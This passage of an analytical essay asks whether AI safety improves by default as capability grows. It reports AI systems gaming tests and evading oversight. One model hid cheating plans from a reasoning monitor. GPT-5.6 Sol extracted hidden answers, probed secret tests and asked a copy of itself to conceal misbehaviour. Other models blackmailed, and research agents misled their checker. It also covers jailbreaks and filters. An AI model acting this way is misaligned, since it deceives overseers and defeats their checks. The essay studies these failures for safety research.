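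Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the leading companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need an agreement with their rivals before they can slow down. According to SMARTmania, he also thinks they could stop on their own. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said he would leave the company if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks.

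Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, and safety staff were over-represented. Those who agreed to take part mainly had something to say, and Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 interviews. It admits that the sample is unrepresentative. The best-known speakers are not doubters. Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Irving at about 50%. Their accounts are useful evidence of how some safety staff experience their employers' priorities, but they cannot show what colleagues who doubt existential risk think.

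Robinson is harder to classify. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the excitement about AI and the predictions of doom, and that he can no longer rule out the catastrophic arguments. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes him as not very worried about existential risk. But in an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson said that a loss of control worries him most, although he thinks it is still a little way off. He wants AI companies to have layers of protection like those at an airport, where a tired mechanic can push the wrong button without causing a crash, and he wants the government to expect this of them.

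Jerry Kaplan, a technology entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is much more clearly a doubter. He told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that existential risk from AI was "made-up" and about as worrying as an alien landing. He sees nothing sinister in the large number of agents in the July attack, since they were copies of one program working in parallel. He accepts that the testers had good reason to switch off the model's usual safety controls, but he blames OpenAI for a badly designed test environment and accuses those responsible of "incompetence and negligence". He thinks AI is a product that companies must test properly, like a toy that a child might choke on, and that talk of agents breaking out diverts attention from the people who ran the test.

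## Whether researchers fix safety problems as they appear

Even if customers refused to buy anything unsafe, ordinary development would make AI safe only if small failures came before large ones, developers corrected the causes, and more capable systems were also easier to control. In 2019 Shah and Christiano both said that seeing how institutions handle comparable problems could change their minds. Christiano said machine learning researchers commonly expect to try a lot of things, run into some problems, and probably solve them. In the interview that Bergal quotes, he said that whether this attitude is right was probably the most important disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

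AI now has its own record to check on two problems, adversarial examples and reward hacking. Researchers described both while they were still mostly harmless, and have had ten years or more to solve them. A fix that corrects the cause should still work when the problem takes a new form and on the next, more capable model. A patch will usually fail at least one of these tests, as the block on Welsh questions does when someone asks in Basque.

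### How much safety research there is

Safety problems get fixed only if somebody works on them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find articles on AI safety, very broadly defined, in a large database of academic papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number more than quadrupled over that period, but AI research also grew overall.

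ETO's newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, do not include safety's overall share of AI research, but it can be estimated. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety therefore accounts for a little under 3%. Rounding and changes to the database could explain much of the increase from 2%.

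The share has risen faster at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 0.3% of their accepted papers as safety papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, based on titles and abstracts. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This count used a narrower definition than ETO's and left out fairness and general reliability. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a traceable link to an established safety organisation, programme or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links, but most of the growth seems to have come from researchers without such ties. This is good evidence for the view that scientists will take up safety unprompted, although the established organisations, programmes and funders may have helped to make the subject respectable.

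A growing number of safety papers does not show that there is enough research, because it measures effort rather than results. The papers may also cluster on a few topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers at these conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and only five were about model organisms, though safety researchers publish much of their work elsewhere.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, looked for useful research that lacks funding. They asked 53 specialists to rate areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. An area was important if solving it would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing over $10 billion, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. All but one of the specialists named at least one area that was both. Another eight areas seemed important but too difficult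 for that budget. The specialists mostly rated their own fields, so their ratings are probably somewhat favorable. The survey's definition of severe harm did not require a risk of extinction.

A small share does not show neglect either, because engineers often build safety into other work. Hardly any papers on bridge design are labeled safety research, although their readers want bridges that stay up. ETO counts about 23,000 articles on autonomous systems between 2019 and 2024, with Bosch, BMW and Honda among the companies that published most. One of those articles could present a better way to detect pedestrians in the rain without using the word "safety". *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counts papers from AI companies, warns that the number may have little to do with what matters. Looking at what happened to particular problems is more informative.

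### Adversarial examples

In December 2013 the Google researcher Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

They work because many tiny changes add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the classifier's score for "ostrich" moves by 0.001, up or down, when any one of these numbers goes from its lowest value to its highest. An attacker shifts every number by 3% of its range, each in the direction that raises the score. The total effect is:

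150,000 × 0.03 × 0.001 = 4.5

That may well be enough to make the classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of the changes would cancel out. A developer who tests the classifier on noisy pictures will therefore almost never discover the weakness.

Researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, although for years these harmed almost nobody. One method that helps is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and train it to respond correctly. It works best against attacks like those used in training, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

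Many other defences failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that ICLR had just accepted. Seven of them relied on making it hard for an attacker to calculate which way to shift each pixel. Athalye and his colleagues found other ways to calculate this, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Those defences had made the classifiers' weakness harder to exploit without fixing it.

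In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared vision models on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers had got wrong. Scores rose almost exactly in step with general accuracy, so ordinary progress dealt with those photographs. But the more accurate models did somewhat worse against an attacker who calculates a new set of changes to the images for each model. All the models had been through some adversarial training, which tends to reduce accuracy, so that trade-off may explain part of this result.

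Language models are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did better on older tests that used tricky or misspelt sentences, but were no better at resisting jailbreaks.

Companies now often filter out harmful requests before they reach the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test based on government rules, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores entirely because the companies' filters blocked the prompts. Among models judged on their own behaviour, scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Some models also scored lower when the prompts were in other languages, with Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 0.12. A filter that never fails would be good enough for a model that people can only use through the company, but it offers no protection once someone can download the model and run it without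 the filter.

By both tests of a real correction, researchers have not removed the cause of adversarial examples in more than twelve years. A doubter can answer that they never needed to, because someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, so companies had little reason to pay for a fix. This reply is fair for images but not for jailbreaks, which people use all the time. Critics of safety by default should reconsider if a defence survives several years of attacks by people who know exactly how it works, and doubters should reconsider if companies still depend on filters when a successful jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon.

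### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described reward hacking in 2016, when the best-known cases came from games. The most successful remedy since then has been to replace reward formulas with people's ratings, which researchers increasingly used to train models from 2017. Ratings suit goals that nobody can specify, such as a helpful answer. But they also created a new loophole, because people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, and models learned to flatter. Ren and colleagues compared chat models and found that the more capable ones were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them.

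When developers train a model to write programs, much of the reward comes from automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass a test without solving the problem. Developers can repair each faulty test they find. They can also have a second model read the first one's reasoning and look for plans to cheat. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for such plans, it learned to leave them out of its written reasoning but often went on cheating.

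In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time.

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its interim submissions to discover the secret tests. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

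The cheating made it impossible to say how capable Sol was. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, but counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR trusts none of these figures. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its safety report.

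In this case, small failures came about ten years before a larger one of the same kind, the attack on Hugging Face, which happened within weeks of METR's report. This sequence supports Shah's expectation that there would be warnings, but counts against his expectation that developers would learn enough from them. Developers corrected many cases of reward hacking, but new ones appeared in the next models.

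The result is especially awkward for people who trust commercial incentives, because customers want programs that work, not models that fake the tests. If models keep cheating for several more generations despite that pressure, a doubter should conclude that ordinary development is not enough to fix the problem.

It is harder to say what should reassure a critic. METR was encouraged that the faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It credited OpenAI with not training Sol against its written reasoning, monitoring the model closely inside the company and sharing what went wrong. But METR might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, so fewer visible faults could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

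METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't settle this, because doing so takes deep access to the company's systems. A critic should therefore be impressed by a fall in cheating only if outsiders with that access find no sign of concealment. METR's own report was not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to approve it before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

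### Whether capability brings control

Adversarial examples and reward hacking are only two problems, and researchers may have chosen to study them because they were hard. Ren and colleagues examined a much wider range of problems. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, but their results give some support to people who expect safety by default.

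They took 26 chat models and used 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, to give each model a single score for general capability. This score accounted for about 71% of the differences between the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is:

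1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank first to fifth in capability, and second, first, third, fifth and fourth in safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and opposite rankings −100%.

Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. These are some of their results:

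| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what people consider morally wrong | 82% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Treating people alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another AI | −43% |
| Avoiding the pursuit of power in text adventure games | −46% |
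| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose closely with capability. Someone who believes in safety by default can cite these, since a company that only trained a bigger model would also have improved its scores on truthfulness and moral knowledge. On the other half, which a critic can cite, more capability made no difference or made the results worse. The high correlations are also open to dispute, because a model that can recognise cruelty in a multiple-choice question may still behave cruelly, and the benchmarks for conduct gave much worse results than the one for moral knowledge.

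Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability progress as safety progress. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they advise researchers to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale". They partly agree with the optimists, because their advice leaves the other problems to ordinary development.

The correlations do not show what caused the improvements. More capable models are often newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training. Some of the progress that looks automatic could therefore have come from deliberate safety work. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier.

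*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with later models. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, mostly as agents that use tools, and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. More knowledgeable models were better at completing customer service tasks (a correlation of 60%), but hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (8%). They were worse at refraining from blackmail and from leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−44%).

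When Wang and colleagues expanded their sample to about 40 models, the figure for jailbreaks rose to 34% and the figure for blackmail and leaks weakened to −16%. The samples are too small to say whether either change was real. An earlier correlation of −64% between two safety benchmarks, based on seven models, disappeared when they tested 18. But in both groups of models, safe behaviour did not rise with capability as reliably as success at ordinary tasks did. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models misuse dangerous tools, likewise found almost no relationship between safety and general quality (10%).

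Wang and colleagues also found that a model can do well on a safety benchmark without distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones. In one benchmark, models classify records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every dangerous case and is right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark combines these two rates into a score of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. A company could raise its score by making a model answer "unsafe" more often, whatever the records show.

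Doubters assume that models become easier to control as they become more capable. Critics should take this premise more seriously if models without special safety training start to show more resistance to jailbreaks and more honesty under pressure as capability rises. If these measures stay flat or fall in much more capable models, where control matters most, doubters should become less confident in the premise.

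### Automated safety research

Researchers may solve more of these problems if the work becomes much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and reward hacking. The study came from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing what Claude can do.

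Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training a small model, and wrote down the method before seeing any results. After about 30 minutes of training, a separate program tested the model for the fault on several benchmarks. The program rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents shared their findings and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

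The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on benchmarks they had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger, which is some evidence that the agents had not just trained the models to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 human researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers covered seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck made it look somewhat better than it was.

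The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers that train the model, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

Cheaper safety research could partly make up for weak incentives. The hypothetical company that bears a tenth of the damage from an accident spent $32 million on safety research and left a 2% risk. If the same research cost a tenth as much, the company would spend only about $8 million and leave a 0.2% risk. At the old price, it would have reached that same level of risk if it had borne all the damage.

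This would help only with faults that somebody can already measure. People had to discover the ten faults and build the benchmarks before the agents could start, and much of that work was dedicated safety research. *Safetywashing*, for example, shares several authors with HarmBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is new or very rare. Some faults may also appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Nobody has tested whether the improvements last after developers train the model extensively for other tasks.

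Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that checked its proposals. None of the methods they report as the best involved cheating, but they warn that a system that tried harder to score well could manipulate the tests or hide what it was doing.

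In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It raised that version's score on an alignment test to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is some evidence against the view that safety will always lag behind capability, and it would be stronger if such methods kept working after further training and against faults that the agents did not know about. If the agents cheat more often as they improve, or their cheating becomes harder to find, there will be less reason to expect automated research to take care of safety.
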